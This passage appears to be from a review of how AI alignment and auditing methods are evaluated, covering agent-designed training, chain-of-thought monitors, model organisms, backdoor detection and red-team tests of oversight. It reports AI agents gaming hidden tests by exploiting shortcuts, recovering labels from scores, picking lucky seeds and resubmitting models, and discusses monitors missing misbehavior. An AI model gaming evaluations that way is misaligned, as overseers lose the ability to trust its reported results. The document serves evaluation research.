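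A higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a safer model. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the leaderboard brought that down to 5.4, and the winner to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Chen and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from four methods on each of two failures, but the results are a reason not to read much into small differences at the top.

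The comparison with human researchers is also uneven. Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, and beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which they had submitted ideas. But the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' score upward and don't treat the comparison as direct.

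In another test of the approach, on a model closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of its alignment training. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is striking for about 2,400 training examples, but the score comes from the same kind of Petri audit on which the agent was trying to improve the checkpoint's results. It doesn't show that the checkpoint was nearly as well aligned as the released model in other respects.

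### Simple and elaborate winners

The agents' methods became more complicated as each August run went on, and the later methods also scored higher. But when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

Some added machinery did seem to help. For sycophancy, the researchers ran separate searches that restricted what the agents could use:

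| What the agents could use | Most of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus self-distillation, where a model learns from its own output probabilities | 18.7% |
| Anything within the main study's rules | 26.4% |

The winning solution from the unrestricted search steered the model's activations away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate the steered version. A method that works on a model's internals therefore succeeded, but these searches were scored only on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. The best solution for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint was much simpler and used examples from templates and public datasets, although the agent wasn't allowed to invent new training methods in that search.

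The April results were also mixed. One method with a PGR of 0.93 combined a probe of the student's activations, a search over random changes to its weights, and the pooled predictions of 16 trained models. A simpler method trained first on the examples the weak teacher was most confident about, then on the rest, and reached 0.68, about three times the human baseline. Neither study gives much reason to think that elaborate methods carry over worse than simple ones.

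### Tasks where reading the reasoning isn't enough

A testbed can also start from cases where the usual simple method fails. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, presents nine tasks about a model's written reasoning. Each has an ordinary test set and a shifted one, because good results on the ordinary set often came from shortcuts in the data. Human reviewers and language models with optimized prompts often did no better than chance.

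No type of method dominated. Narrow classifiers, language models that read the reasoning, and an agent with interpretability tools each performed best on some tasks. A combination of all the methods, selected on the ordinary test sets and scored on the shifted ones, beat human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe an earlier version in more detail. One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. They ran the model 50 times from each point and kept only cases where at least 45 runs agreed. Long reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so they balanced the test examples by length to prevent a method from succeeding just by counting tokens.

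Every probe had an AUC above 0.90 on the shifted version, while the GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance, nearly always predicting that the model was about to stop. The main score is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used, so random guessing scores 0.25 and always saying yes scores zero.

The probes' lead partly reflects how Ivanova and colleagues chose the tasks. They looked for tasks where a language model reading the text falls short, because a task it already solves leaves no room to improve on reading. As a result, the testbed can't be used to estimate how often probes beat reading in general. In the five-task forerunner, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, methods trained on each task also did well where standard monitors struggled. The wins don't necessarily depend on access to activations, since a classifier that uses only word frequencies was among the better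 methods in the nine-task version.

A shifted test isn't always harder. The shifted version of the stopping task trained methods on a mix of other subjects and tested them on math puzzles. The SAE probes and the word-frequency classifier did better after this training than after training on math puzzles, probably because the mixed data was more varied.

### What each remedy can fix

Most proposed remedies address only one source of bias:

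| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Several training recipes for each behavior | Signals left by one recipe | Proposal, though the problem is well documented |
| Separate builders and testers | Tuning a tool to known answers | In use, but planted signals remain |
| Tasks chosen by outsiders | Favorable choice of tasks | Proposal for auditing tools, with support from other fields |
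| Random and strong simple baselines | Weak comparisons | Strong |
| Equal access | Giving one method more information or effort | In use, but depends on what "equal" means |
| Hidden, shifted test sets | Overfitting to the test | Mixed |
| A natural-behavior test before claiming usefulness | Reliance on planted signals | One clear example; as a requirement, a proposal |

Adding baselines is the fix with the best evidence because it can change a conclusion immediately, as it did when SAEs were compared with better probes and partly random autoencoders. The August study could also have compared the agents' methods with a standard fine-tuning recipe, tuned for the same number of attempts. That would have shown how much the agents' ideas added to ordinary trial and error.

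Using several recipes would at least reveal when a tool depends on one of them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that builders report how often each organism shows its behavior, and that they include organisms distilled from DPO-trained ones as difficult test cases that are easy to produce. But a harder organism isn't necessarily a more realistic one. When the researchers mixed unrelated data into the training of distilled organisms, activation oracles became 17.4 percentage points less accurate on students of transcript-trained teachers and 9.8 points more accurate on students of document-trained teachers. These numbers don't show which version is closer to a natural behavior. Choosing organisms because tools fail on them would also bias the testbed, this time against those tools.

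Wang and colleagues try to measure realism directly, and recommend DPO and merging to preserve it. They warn that builders could over-optimize these measures, which are only proxies for realism. Neither team tested whether scores on its improved model organisms predict how well tools work on natural behavior.

The longest trial of separating builders from testers comes from a US intelligence research program on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how test teams planted backdoors in models and ran other teams' detectors on a withheld set of models. This kept the designers from tuning their detectors to the answers, as the blind auditing game at Anthropic also did. Even so, a detector that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting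 it took considerable work.

The program also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass, for example, may have a weakness that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. A detector that flags a supposedly clean model may therefore have found a real flaw, which makes the answer key less certain.

Letting outsiders choose the tasks should reduce the kind of inflated results that neutral comparisons revealed in bioinformatics. The August study has some of this protection because the agents that invented the methods didn't pick the benchmarks. But outsiders can choose tasks that a method was never meant for, so they need to say which intended use each task represents.

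Equal access is hard to arrange. If a task hides the beginning of a model's reasoning and asks about it, the activations on the later text still contain information about the hidden part, so a probe has evidence that a reader of the remaining text does not. Ivanova and colleagues list this as a way for probes to cheat. Pando avoided such problems by giving every method the same examples, though this put questioning at a disadvantage.

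### How hidden tests fail

The April study shows two ways a method can pass a hidden test without solving the intended problem. The first is to use a shortcut that also works on the shifted data. On math, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were right more often. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting such patterns also did well on the shifted math and coding tests, because the shift made the problems different or harder but left the shortcuts in place.

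The agents could also learn about the hidden labels from their scores. If an agent changes its answer to one yes-or-no question and its score rises, the new answer is correct. Some agents used this method to recover the labels for the five predictions they were least sure of. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Submission limits prevented these tricks only when they were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated in this environment. But even when an agent is honest, unlimited scoring makes a test set more like training data.

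In August, the agents had to submit trained models rather than predictions, and a separate evaluator kept the hidden benchmark out of their reach. This stops agents from exploiting individual answers, but the benchmarks may still miss things that matter. The rule for rejecting methods that damaged a model's abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points, and scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winners.

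Testing on natural behavior is the most direct check on planted signals, and is how Karvonen and colleagues found that three promising tools gave no uplift. Researchers can make the setting realistic without knowing the right answer in advance. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that start from real, public coding sessions and let an automated auditor continue them over several turns. An auditor that invents a whole scenario may introduce inconsistencies that reveal the test. Continuing a real session reduces that risk, but the sessions have no labels for misbehavior, so somebody still has to judge what the model did.

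### From planted misbehavior to a safety assessment

Developers also use planted misbehavior to judge whether their oversight is good enough. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, have argued for testing oversight by trying to defeat it. A red team produces misbehavior that it hopes the overseers will miss. If the red team tries hard and the overseers still catch the misbehavior, developers have some reason to think the overseers would also catch a model that misbehaved on its own.

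How far we can trust overseers who catch planted misbehavior depends on whether the planted cases are at least as hard to catch as real ones would be. Suppose the overseers catch all of 59 planted attempts. If those attempts are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the overseers catch at least 95% of attempts like them (because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). That bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attempts. If a capable model hides its misbehavior better than the red team can, the real catch rate could be far lower, and planting more easy cases wouldn't reveal it.

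For this purpose, planted cases that are too easy are much worse than ones that are too hard, because they create false confidence rather than excess caution. A narrowly fine-tuned model organism that reveals its subject on random web text may be too easy in this way. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, as on the hurdle view.

The August study by Chen and colleagues shows why planting is still useful. Their monitor checked the agents' work on 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, most of which were agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. That count doesn't show how many cheats the monitor missed. Planting known cheats among the transcripts would give an estimate, but only for cheats as easy to spot as the planted ones, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.
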